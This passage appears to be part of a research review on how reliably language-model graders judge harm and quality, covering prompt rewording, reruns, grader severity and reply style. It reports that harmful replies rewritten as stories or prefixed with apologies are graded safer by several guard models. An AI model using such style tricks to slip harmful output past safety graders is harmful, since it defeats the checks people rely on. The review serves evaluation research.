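| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The graders in Weng and colleagues' study clearly respond to a policy's meaning, and less to its phrasing. The lenient policy changed at least 32% of verdicts, and all but one of those changes went from unsafe to safe. The largest effect of any equivalent rewrite was 10.4%, which occurred when Gemini graded with a policy whose sentence structure had been changed. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that graders react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength.

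That smaller response can still matter, because moving the exceptions to the front changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts, more than many gaps between published safety scores. In one clear case, an agent had rightly refused an illegal request. A grader called the refusal unsafe on every run until the exceptions were moved, and then called it safe, although the move should have made no difference.

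The paper rates GPT-5.6 Sol "fragile" because 31% of its changed verdicts came from equivalent rewrites of clear cases. But rewrites changed no more of its verdicts than reruns did, so most of those changes are probably noise. The result is encouraging, but one larger model isn't enough to show that greater capability solves the problem.

The results also suggest that the effect of the prompt depends on the grader. GPT-5.4 mini was the steadiest of the four smaller graders under the first policy and the least steady under a second one. For any two graders, the sets of verdicts that changed overlapped by less than 20%. A team therefore can't find one wording that is safe for every grader, but averaging over several graders should cancel much of the effect.

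Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, seem to contradict the finding that graders follow policy changes. The 13 graders they tested, mostly on users' requests, largely kept to their own standard of what is unsafe when the stated definition departed from it. However, Weng and colleagues made a familiar standard more tolerant, while Alloula and colleagues changed what counted as unsafe, for example by declaring sexual content acceptable or neutral information about a sensitive subject unsafe. The graders did use new facts. Explaining recent slang raised their average F1 score, which combines precision and the share of unsafe requests caught, by 0.06. A company with an unusual policy should therefore test whether its grader applies that policy before refining its wording.

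### Small edits and different rating scales

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made even smaller changes: typos in five words, three extra line breaks, or five synonyms. Seven graders rated the quality of summaries, conversations and images, not harm. The researchers fitted a *graded response model*, which gives the probability of a rating of *k* or higher:

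*P*(rating ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*θ* − *β*ₖ)))

Here *θ* is the item's quality, which is the same under every version of the prompt. Each version has its own slope *α* and thresholds *β*ₖ, so the model attributes differences between versions to the prompt. Within each version, Choi and colleagues measured how much *θ* varied among items with the same rating. They then took the standard deviation of this measure across the four versions, divided it by the mean, and accepted results up to 0.10.

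No grader met this standard on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.06 and GPT-4o mini 0.60. Results for images ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, even though their quality scores had an estimated reliability of at least 0.80. A grader with high reliability can therefore still behave differently after a trivial edit.

The measure can miss a uniform change in severity, which matters for harm grading. If a typo made a grader uniformly stricter, all the thresholds would move together, but the spread of quality within each rating could stay much the same. A harm study should therefore compare the thresholds directly.

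Choi and colleagues recommend detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning as remedies. For GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a conversation was, the figure fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions and to 0.01 when they added reasoning. But for GPT-4o mini, adding reasoning made ratings on all five conversation criteria less consistent, so a team can't assume the remedy will work for its own grader.

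In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten graders with every combination of three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales. The graders rated the toxicity of 521 sentences that 15 people had each rated from 1 to 7. The choice of model had the largest effect, as in Messing's data. Detailed prompts with examples reduced the average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points. Ratings on a scale from −3 to 3 were 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because graders treated zero as neutral rather than as the middle of the scale.

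These biases are small, and matching them would be a good result for most published graders. The researchers told a language model to write the sentences at different levels of toxicity, so clear examples of every level were common. Deciding whether a long reply gives usable help with fraud is probably harder than rating these sentences.

### Running the same prompt again

A grader can give different verdicts on the same item even at temperature zero, though many teams assume it won't. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested this with the open-source safety evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software didn't set a temperature, so the grader ran at the provider's default of 1.0, and verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about half the time over 20 runs. At zero, verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when the model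 was restricted to its single most likely next token. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer let users set the temperature.

Seven items near the decision boundary can't show how often this happens in a whole benchmark. The rerun figures from Weng and colleagues, 0.7% to 6.8% at temperature zero, give a better estimate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that earlier tests found the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% at temperature 1.

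Raising the temperature seems to make a grader's scores noisier without changing its overall standard. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a grader scored 30 replies for sycophancy five times each. The standard deviation of repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the correlation between average scores and the intended order stayed at about 0.88. Sunkavalli compared essay marks at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and no grader's average moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

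Random noise therefore matters most when someone acts on a single borderline verdict. In Messing's full design, it contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the benchmark's average. The variance between repeats was 0.001 for specialized advice but 0.033 for sex crimes, so a rerun is more useful in some categories than others.

The tested model's replies also vary, and this variation is easy to confuse with the grader's. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one fixed grader judged new replies from Llama 3.1 8B at each temperature, and the rate of changed outcomes rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Most of the increase presumably came from the replies, since only the tested model's temperature changed. To separate the two sources, a researcher has to save each reply and grade it more than once.

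### A pre-registered audit of essay graders

Sunkavalli's essay study combines generalizability theory and Rasch models more fully than any other study of language-model graders. Twelve models each marked 977 Portuguese essays three times, with no missing marks. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. All 110,571 model calls, including those for an English set and later checks, cost about $460 in total.

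The harshest and most generous graders differed by 219 points out of 1,000, but all the graders' correlations with human marks were between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores constant differences, so a team that chose its grader by correlation would not have seen this gap. On the English essays, two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the strictest and most lenient language models differed by 15% to 33%. Some of that contrast arises because the most extreme of 11 graders will differ more than two people do, but the standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times as large.

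Updates to a model changed its marks too:

| Change of model | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes in strictness were larger than chance would explain. Sonnet became more generous and then much harsher, so the changes don't follow a general direction within a company. A similar update to a harm grader could make an unchanged model look safer or more dangerous. Agreement with human marks also changed in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same, which would have made the shifts in strictness hard to notice.

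Graders' strictness also varied from one set of essays to another. Llama 3.3 70B's marks were above the human marks by 3% of the scale in Portuguese and below them by 19% of the scale in English. The two sets differ in language, subject, rubric and human raters, so any of these could explain the difference. Sunkavalli also ran a more informative test, in which the graders marked some of the same Portuguese essays with one overall score instead of five separate ones. Their strictness changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks. For several graders, changing the rubric had as large an effect as changing the set of essays.

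Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the graders in nearly the same order of strictness, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89. Rewording the English rubric changed the order more, with a tau of 0.56. A severity parameter estimated with one prompt was therefore a good guide to severity with the next prompt in Portuguese but a poor one in English.

The Rasch model didn't fit these data well. Infit values ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, so the marks were more predictable than they would be under the model, probably because each grader gave all five scores in one reply. Sunkavalli uses the model descriptively and found that plain averages ranked the graders in the same order of strictness. Because every grader marked every essay, those averages already compare the graders fairly. The Rasch model is more useful when marks are missing.

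The grader's 16.7% share of the variance in this study refers to a single mark, so it isn't comparable with Messing's 43.8%. Sunkavalli's variance components imply that the grader's strictness would account for about 96% of the variance in one grader's average across all 977 essays. In Messing's study, strictness accounted for about 1% of the variance in a single harm verdict. Essay graders thus seem to differ more in overall strictness than those harm graders did, though overall differences also have less room to appear when harm is rare.

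### Which conditions each study crossed

| Study | Material | Graders | Grading prompts | Also varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messing | 141 replies | 3 | 5 wordings | temperature, 8 repeats |
| Zhang, main experiment | replies to 400 requests from 6 models | 1 | 12 | none |
| Mu | 730 replies | 1 shared model, plus the HarmBench classifier | 5 procedures on the shared model | type of attack |
| Weng and colleagues | up to 500 agent records | 5 | original policy and 5 rewrites | 3 repeats of the original |
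| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | 521 sentences | 10 | 3 levels of detail | 4 rating scales |
| Choi and colleagues | summaries, conversations, images | 7 | 4 versions | quality criterion |
| Sunkavalli | 977 Portuguese essays | 12 | 1, with a second wording for some essays | 3 repeats |

None of these studies rewrote the graded material in another format while keeping its content. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) used six graders and six criteria, but only one prompt for grading replies. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports different safety results for multiple-choice and open-ended tests, but the tested model gives a new answer in each format, so the content changes too. Eiras and colleagues did rewrite the same replies in several styles for four graders, but they did not also vary the grading prompt.

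No published study of harmfulness appears to cross grader, grading prompt and response format, so nobody seems to have measured whether, for example, rewording the prompt could remove one grader's leniency toward stories but not another's. A pilot with 50 replies, each rewritten in four formats and graded by three graders using five prompts, would need only 3,000 verdicts. At Sunkavalli's average cost per call, the verdicts would cost about $12, though longer replies would cost more and people would still have to check the rewrites.

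## Experiments that change a reply's style and keep its harm fixed

A researcher can measure how response format affects a grader's verdicts by having it grade the same content in two styles with the same grading prompt. If people agree that both versions are equally harmful, a consistent difference between the verdicts is bias.

### The paired design

Suppose a researcher has 200 harmful replies written as lists, and a language model rewrites each one as a story. People who haven't seen the lists' labels label all 200 stories as harmful too. The grader then labels both versions. It flags only the list in 14 pairs and only the story in 4. It therefore misses 10 more stories than lists, so its false negative rate is 5 percentage points higher for stories.

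*McNemar's test* checks whether chance could explain this difference. The researcher sets aside the 182 pairs with matching verdicts and treats the other 18 as coin tosses, because a grader with no style bias is equally likely to change its verdict in either direction. Such a grader would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 about 3% of the time. A 9 to 9 split of the same 18 pairs would be no evidence of bias. The harm cancels out, as it does in the comparison of two graders who label the same replies, so the counts also give the size of the effect: this grader is ln(14 / 4), or about 1.3 logits, more lenient toward stories.

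Some of the 18 changes would probably have happened without any rewriting. The researcher can measure this background rate by grading the lists a second time, much as Weng and colleagues reran their original prompt. Random changes go in both directions about equally often, so they would be lopsided only by chance. This is no longer true if the researcher looks only at replies the grader got right the first time, because a random change can then only produce a new mistake. A study that reports the share of correct verdicts that flipped therefore has to compare it with the share that flips on a plain rerun.

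*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured this background rate for nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers repeated the same prompt, added a random string to the system prompt, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. None of these gives the grader new information. Averaged over the three tests, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 2% to 9% across models. The researchers chose items that graders were likely to be uncertain about, so the rate for ordinary benchmark replies should be lower.

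With this much noise, a small study can easily miss a real bias. If restyling changed 7.5% of verdicts on harmful replies in one direction and 2.5% in the other, a researcher would need about 310 harmful replies for an 80% chance of a significant result.

### Lists, news reports and stories

Eiras and colleagues had Mistral's Nemo model rewrite each of their 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies three times: as a list of at least three points, as formal news and as a story. They instructed the model to keep the meaning, keywords and information. The new human labels matched the old ones for every list and story and for 99 of the 100 news versions. The percentages below are error rates, with the number of replies out of 50 in brackets.

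| Grader | Error | Original | List | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | harmful reply graded safe | 12% (6) | 14% (7) | 24% (12) | 36% (18) |
| HarmBench classifier | harmless reply graded harmful | 22% (11) | 16% (8) | 20% (10) | 14% (7) |
| ShieldGemma | harmful reply graded safe | 50% (25) | 48% (24) | 52% (26) | 70% (35) |
| ShieldGemma | harmless reply graded harmful | 10% (5) | 10% (5) | 8% (4) | 4% (2) |
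| Llama Guard 3 | harmful reply graded safe | 4% (2) | 2% (1) | 4% (2) | 2% (1) |
| Llama Guard 3 | harmless reply graded harmful | 12% (6) | 12% (6) | 16% (8) | 18% (9) |
| WildGuard | harmful reply graded safe | 2% (1) | 2% (1) | 2% (1) | 12% (6) |
| WildGuard | harmless reply graded harmful | 12% (6) | 10% (5) | 10% (5) | 6% (3) |

Stories had the largest effect. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harmful replies when they were written as stories, ShieldGemma missed 10 more, and WildGuard missed 5 more. Llama Guard 3 missed 1 fewer but wrongly flagged 3 more harmless replies.

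The paper doesn't report how many verdicts changed in each direction, but the totals limit the possible p-values. The HarmBench classifier's is below 0.001 if all 12 changes went the same way. It rises to 0.02 at most, if the classifier missed 18 stories whose originals it had caught and caught the 6 whose originals it had missed. ShieldGemma's increase is significant if no more than five verdicts went the other way. WildGuard's is not significant, because even five changes out of five have a p-value of 0.06. The table contains 24 comparisons with the originals, so a p-value of 0.02 alone would be modest evidence. The evidence for a story effect is stronger than that because results for three of the four graders changed in the same direction.

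These three graders also raised fewer false alarms on stories, so they were more lenient toward stories in general. The HarmBench classifier and WildGuard each flagged 55 originals, but they flagged only 39 and 47 of the 100 stories, respectively. Llama Guard 3 flagged 54 originals and 58 stories. The effect of format therefore depends on the grader (a grader × format interaction), and a single correction for stories would push Llama Guard 3's results further in the wrong direction.

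Most of a style's effect on a published harm rate could come from harmless replies. In the earlier example of a benchmark with 5% harmful replies, the HarmBench classifier reported a rate of about 25%. If all the replies were stories, it would report 17%. About one point of that drop would come from missing more harmful replies, and the rest from fewer false alarms. A model that answered in stories would look safer, and its reported rate would be closer to the true 5%, although the classifier would miss three times as many of its harmful replies.

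The evidence on news and lists is weaker. The HarmBench classifier missed six more harmful replies when they were rewritten as news, which is statistically significant only if no verdict changed in the other direction. The other three graders missed at most one more. With lists, every grader made one or two fewer mistakes overall, which could easily be chance. Some originals were already lists. The one that Eiras and colleagues print has numbered points with bold headings, so rewriting it as bullet points would hardly change it.

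Length may also explain part of the story effect, since the rewriting model was not instructed to keep it fixed. Each grader labeled each text only once, at temperature zero, so the study has no background rate of its own for comparison.

### Paraphrases and unusual styles

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested more rewrites of each reply but checked their meaning less thoroughly. They gave paraphrased replies to two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1, and counted an original as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases received the opposite safe or unsafe label. One guard model, for example, gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, so it labeled the second refusal unsafe.

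| Guard model's score for the original | Flipped by ordinary paraphrases | Flipped by unusual styles |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | 0.1% to 0.8% | 6% to 49% |
| Borderline | 24% to 83% | 69% to 91% |
| Clearly unsafe | 36% to 75% | 20% to 85% |

The ranges cover the six guard models. The unusual styles were Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. Ordinary paraphrases often made a clearly unsafe reply look safe, but rarely made a clearly safe one look unsafe.

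These rates overstate how often a single rewrite changes a verdict. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of changing the verdict, at least one of ten would do so for about 40% of the originals. The figures for clearly unsafe replies may also rest on few cases, since one of them, 35.71%, would fit 5 replies out of 14.

Some rewrites also changed the meaning. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, wrote the paraphrases and decided which ones had kept the original meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning by the researchers' own standard, though keeping only its most confident decisions could raise that share. One accepted paraphrase turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The paraphrase had turned a remark about keeping people out into ordinary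 security advice, so the higher score may have been right. The experiment shows that guard models react strongly to wording, but not how many of the changed verdicts were mistakes. It also doesn't isolate the effect of formal language, because the results for legal language are pooled with those for the other three styles.

### Apologies, extra length and invented sources

General chat models with a grading prompt may react differently from guard models. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 chat models, mostly from 2024. Each model saw two replies to the same request and chose the safer one or declared a tie. The 2,303 pairs came from 576 prompts written by safety annotators. Half the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material, and the rest concerned sexual content, toxicity, misinformation or self-harm.

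The researchers made one change to a reply at a time. They opened it with an apology, reworded it at greater length, attributed it to an invented source, or closed it with a friendly offer of further help. They then ran two tests.

In the *tie test*, a grader compares a reply with an altered copy of itself, and the correct answer is a tie. The result is the grader's net preference, which is the percentage of comparisons in which it picks the altered copy as safer minus the percentage in which it picks the original. In the *win-rate test*, the researchers compare replies from two models, alter all of one model's replies, and measure how much that model's share of wins changes. The grader sees every comparison in both orders, which cancels any preference for the first or second reply.

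| Grader | Apology, tie test | Apology, win-rate test | Added length, tie test | Invented source, tie test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −25 | −10 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −14 | −4 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | −9 | −7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −12 | −16 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +8 | −19 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +1 | +2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −5 | −4 |
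| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −22 | −9 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −5 | −3 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | +8 | −48 |

Nine of the 11 graders usually rated the apologetic copy safer. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for it was 97 points in the detailed results and 98 in the paper's text. Command R more often rated the copy without the apology safer, and the apology had little effect on Command R Plus, from the same company.

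In the tie test, the two texts differ only in the apology, so even a slight preference can decide every comparison. A preference of 97 points therefore doesn't mean that an apology would get 97% of harmful replies graded safe. The win-rate test is closer to real use because the replies also differ in content, and its largest shift was 15 points. Neither test measures a false negative rate, since no grader had to classify a reply on its own as harmful or safe. The added apology also included a refusal, so the tests can't separate the effect of politeness from the effect of appearing to refuse.

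The win-rate shifts for apologies are much larger than the graders' own noise. On a plain rerun at temperature zero, Mixtral repeated all its verdicts and GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its own. Most of those changes canceled out, so no win rate moved by more than 0.6 points.

Added length had little effect. Seven graders preferred the shorter copy in the tie test, one was neutral, and no win rate moved by more than 2 points. The result for Command R is less reliable because that model wrote the longer versions and may favor its own text. The researchers checked only informally that the longer replies kept their meaning, though a loss large enough to matter would probably have moved the win rates more. Earlier studies found that graders prefer longer answers, but those answers often contained more information. The preference for length in quality grading also varies by model, from +0.44 for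 Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4 in *Judging the Judges* (2026).

Ten of the 11 graders disfavored invented sources, but only Command R did so strongly. A false claim with a fake academic reference may mislead more readers, so a grader could reasonably rate it less safe, and the preference isn't always bias. But misinformation made up only 6% of the pairs, so this explanation can't account for most of the effect. The friendly closing offer had no consistent effect, with net preferences between −17 and +10 in the tie test.

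Agreement with people poorly predicted robustness. Llama 3 70B agreed with the human majority most often, in 71% of cases, but had a net preference of 66 points for apologies. Command R Plus hardly reacted to apologies but had one of the two lowest agreement rates, 62%. A grader can agree with human labels by relying on apologies if most of the safe replies in the dataset contain one.

### Panels reduce the bias but don't remove it

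Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also had the graders vote in panels. One panel had the larger models from each family, and another had the smaller ones. The researchers picked a third panel by hand, combining Command R Plus, chosen for its robustness, with Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, which agreed well with people and were affected in opposite ways by the order of the replies.

The hand-picked panel was the least sensitive of the three panels in both tests, but apologies and order still affected it. All three panels agreed with people in 70% or 71% of cases. The small models individually agreed with people in 62% to 69% of cases, so combining them in a panel improved agreement.

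A majority vote removes errors that the panel's members don't share. When the order of the replies changed, Llama 3 70B's preferences shifted by 18 points toward the first reply and Claude 3 Sonnet's by 16 points toward the second, so these biases could largely cancel out. But both models favored apologies, and together they can outvote Command R Plus. The panel's results also somewhat overstate its performance because the researchers chose its members using the same pairs they then tested it on.

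### Tests on newer graders

The most direct test of layout on newer models comes from RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source library that generates altered replies and checks whether a grader still gives the expected label. The researchers used it to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o as graders, with replies from HarmBench and from FORTRESS, a benchmark of misuse that threatens national security or public safety.

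The layout changes added or removed blank lines, inserted extra spaces, or indented lines. They left every word in place, so they couldn't change the harm. GPT-4o mini also paraphrased the replies and wrote longer and shorter versions. Gemini 3 Pro checked the results, and a human reviewer accepted them without edits. Each score below is the share of correct labels, averaged across the four graders.

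| Change to the reply | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeated copies) | 83.3% | 68.2% |
| Layout only, three versions | 72.5% to 82.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Longer | 65.0% | 76.7% |
| Shorter | 72.5% | not reported |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changing a reply's layout worsens graders' performance more than changing its wording. Their HarmBench results fit this conclusion, but their FORTRESS results contradict it. On FORTRESS, the graders did almost as well with extra spaces or indented lines as with exact copies, and did worst with paraphrases.

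Neither pattern is reliable. According to the paper, each benchmark contributed ten replies, though many of the HarmBench percentages are consistent with fifteen. With ten replies, one verdict changes a grader's score by 10 points. The graders were also wrong on about a third of the unaltered HarmBench copies, so a low score after a layout change partly reflects mistakes they would have made anyway. The library would be more informative if it contained a few hundred replies and if each grader's verdict on an altered reply were compared with its verdict on the original.

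*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* has more data, but on a milder kind of harm. It uses 300 replies to requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. GPT-4o mini edited each reply in ten ways. The edits made a reply more formal or more conversational, put the verdict at the beginning or the end, or made the reply shorter or longer. Six graders, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged the versions.

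Each grader usually gave the different versions of a reply the same safety verdict, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was much lower. This gap appears when nearly all verdicts are the same. In a related test with translated replies, Command A's safety verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was 0.09. A grader that calls almost everything safe will be consistent across styles even if it barely evaluates each version.

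The study can't show how graders treat openly dangerous instructions in different styles. The researchers didn't restyle replies to violent or criminal requests, because most of those replies were standard refusals with little variety. Some edits also strengthened or weakened a reply's endorsement of a decision, which can change how safe financial advice is, so a different verdict on those versions may be correct.

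*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of added wording on eight graders. Most barely changed their verdicts, but a few changed them much more often than they contradicted themselves.

No published study appears to have repeated the story test with human-checked labels on a general chat model released in 2026. The low background rates in *Jagged Judges* don't show whether such a model grades stories more leniently, because a grader can always give the same verdict on identical input and still be consistently more lenient toward stories.

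### Do longer refusals look safer?

If graders took extra words as a sign of safety, a benchmark could favor models that explain their refusals at length. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, using refusals from three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on a different kind of safe answer. A grader scored each reply from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful).

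Among 998 refusals of 6 to 95 words, longer refusals tended to receive slightly higher harm scores (correlation 0.208), but length accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores. The version trained on fixed refusals averaged 17 words per refusal and the most verbose version averaged 71, yet both had a mean harm score of 1.09.

The correlation doesn't show that length caused the higher scores. It depends entirely on about 37 refusals that scored above 1. A longer refusal has more room for a questionable detail, and some of these replies may not have been full refusals, since they were classified using another language-model rubric.

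In a controlled comparison, Zhang and colleagues also paired each request with either a short refusal or a padded one that added no content. Both received the safest rating, 1, so padding didn't make refusals look more harmful. The comparison couldn't have detected padding making them look less harmful, because no reply can score better than 1. A better test would pad replies that normally score 2 or 3, where a bias could move the score in either direction.

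### Direction and size by style

The table combines the restyling results. "More lenient" means a grader was less likely to call a reply harmful, or more likely to pick it as the safer of two replies.

| Style of reply | Direction | Size | Graders tested | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured (lists, changed layout) | No consistent direction | Lists: at most 1 of 50 harmful replies and 3 of 50 harmless ones; layout: small on FORTRESS, larger on HarmBench | 4 guard models and classifiers from 2024; 4 chat models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Weak: few replies, and the two benchmarks disagree |
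| Formal (news) | More lenient for the HarmBench classifier, little change for others | 6 more of 50 harmful replies missed by one grader, at most 1 more by the other three | 4 guard models and classifiers from 2024 | Weak: one small study and a borderline result |
| Narrative (stories) | More lenient for three graders, slightly stricter for Llama Guard 3 | 12, 10 and 5 more of 50 harmful replies missed; 1 fewer for Llama Guard 3 | 4 guard models and classifiers from 2024 | Moderate for the HarmBench classifier, weaker for the others; people confirmed the labels |
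| Verbose | Ignored or slightly disfavored by most | Net preference from −25 to +8; win rates moved by 2 points or less | 11 chat models, mostly from 2024 | Moderate for choosing between replies, weak for single verdicts |
| Apologetic | More lenient for nine graders, stricter for Command R, almost no change for Command R Plus | Net preference from −49 to +97; win-rate shifts from −8 to +15 | 11 chat models, mostly from 2024 | Strong for choosing between replies with these models; the effect on false negative rates is unknown |

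## Format preferences in quality grading

Lists and layout changes had no consistent effect on harm verdicts, but formatting matters much more in quality grading, where a language model often reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Several 2026 studies gave graders the same content with and without formatting, or put good formatting on wrong answers.

### Markdown against plain prose

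Markdown is a set of symbols that chat software displays as headings, bullet points and bold text. *Judging the Judges* (April 2026, later revised) tested five graders on answers to 50 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each answer in both markdown and plain prose, and the graders compared the two versions. They could declare a tie, which was the correct verdict. A grader's *style bias* is the share of comparisons in which it chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose.

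| Grader | Style bias | Chose markdown in the 30 pairs that people also judged | Preference for a padded answer | Chose a full answer over a cut one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | −0.04 | 96% |

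The preference depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics, but Claude had no net preference in creative writing. GPT-4o's average bias was small, but its bias was +0.40 for factual questions and −0.45 for creative writing. Each of these figures comes from only 20 comparisons.

Headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to use, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. To check, the paper's author and a volunteer read 30 of the pairs and picked the version they would rather read and use. They picked markdown 57% of the time, well below the rate for four of the five graders. Two people are a very small sample, though, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. They also saw the formatting as it appears on screen, while a language model reads the raw symbols. But the percentages understate Llama's preference, because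 the graders could declare ties and the people never did, and Llama chose markdown 22 times and prose once.

The order of the answers mattered more than the study's test of position bias suggests. The test used identical answers, and no grader favored one position by more than 0.04, but order can still affect a grader's choice when the answers differ. The first version of the study always put the markdown answer first, and all five graders had a style bias of at least 0.76. Adding the same pairs in reverse order produced the lower figures in the table, and GPT-4o's fell the most.

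*Reliability without Validity* measured position bias on ordinary pairs of answers and found more of it in some graders. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored one position 62.5% of the time, or 0.25 on the scale of *Judging the Judges* if there are no ties. Its verdicts hardly changed on a rerun, so the bias wasn't random noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias.

### Length

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reports that researchers in 2023 and 2024 found that graders tended to favor long answers. They found the same tendency in reward models, which score answers during a language model's training.

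Newer controlled tests show that the direction of length bias depends on the model. In *Judging the Judges*, padding answers from an average of 64 words to 178 made three graders more likely to prefer them and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly less likely. An earlier version of the paper wrongly reported that all five graders preferred the shorter answer, because it scored verdicts by an answer's position instead of its length. All five usually preferred a full answer to one cut to 40% of its length, but a grader biased toward long answers would do the same.

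*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of right and wrong solutions to math problems. The one built on DeBERTa, an older language model, picked the right solution 84% of the time when that solution was wordy and 50% of the time when it was concise. The other four did better when the right solution was concise.

*Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of its 21 graders, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which clearly favored padded answers in the controlled test. A near-zero correlation across ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that a grader ignores length.

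### Attempts to reduce the markdown preference

*Judging the Judges* compared a minimal grading prompt with eight alternatives. For the four alternatives in the paper's main results, the table shows the change in agreement with human labels, in percentage points, averaged over the five graders. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers from chat models. In LLMBar, one answer is clearly better, but the other has superficially attractive features.

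| Strategy | Calls per comparison | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts differ | 2 | +2.1 | −6.1 |
| Score five criteria from 1 to 10 and compare the totals | 1 | +1.0 | −1.4 |
| Reason step by step before the verdict | 1 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| All three together | 2 | +4.7 | −4.6 |

The other four strategies were a majority vote by one model at three temperatures, a panel of models from different families, a reference-guided prompt, and a fuller combination. Their results appear only in the paper's supplementary material.

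The effect varied widely between graders, which the averages don't show. On MT-Bench, using all three methods together raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71%, but changed the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o by less than one point. Grading in both orders did badly on LLMBar because a tie is always wrong there. It lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73% to 62%.

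These strategies did less to reduce the markdown preference. Step-by-step reasoning worked best, lowering the style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Grading in both orders changed the bias by at most 0.06. With all three methods together, Claude's bias rose to 0.73, although its agreement with people improved by more than 11 points. A team that chose its prompt by agreement with human labels could therefore get a grader that is more sensitive to formatting.

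Step-by-step reasoning also had the side effect of raising GPT-4o's preference for longer, padded answers from −0.04 (almost neutral) to +0.26. The paper recommends giving all answers the same formatting before grading, but didn't test this.

### Wrong answers in professional formatting

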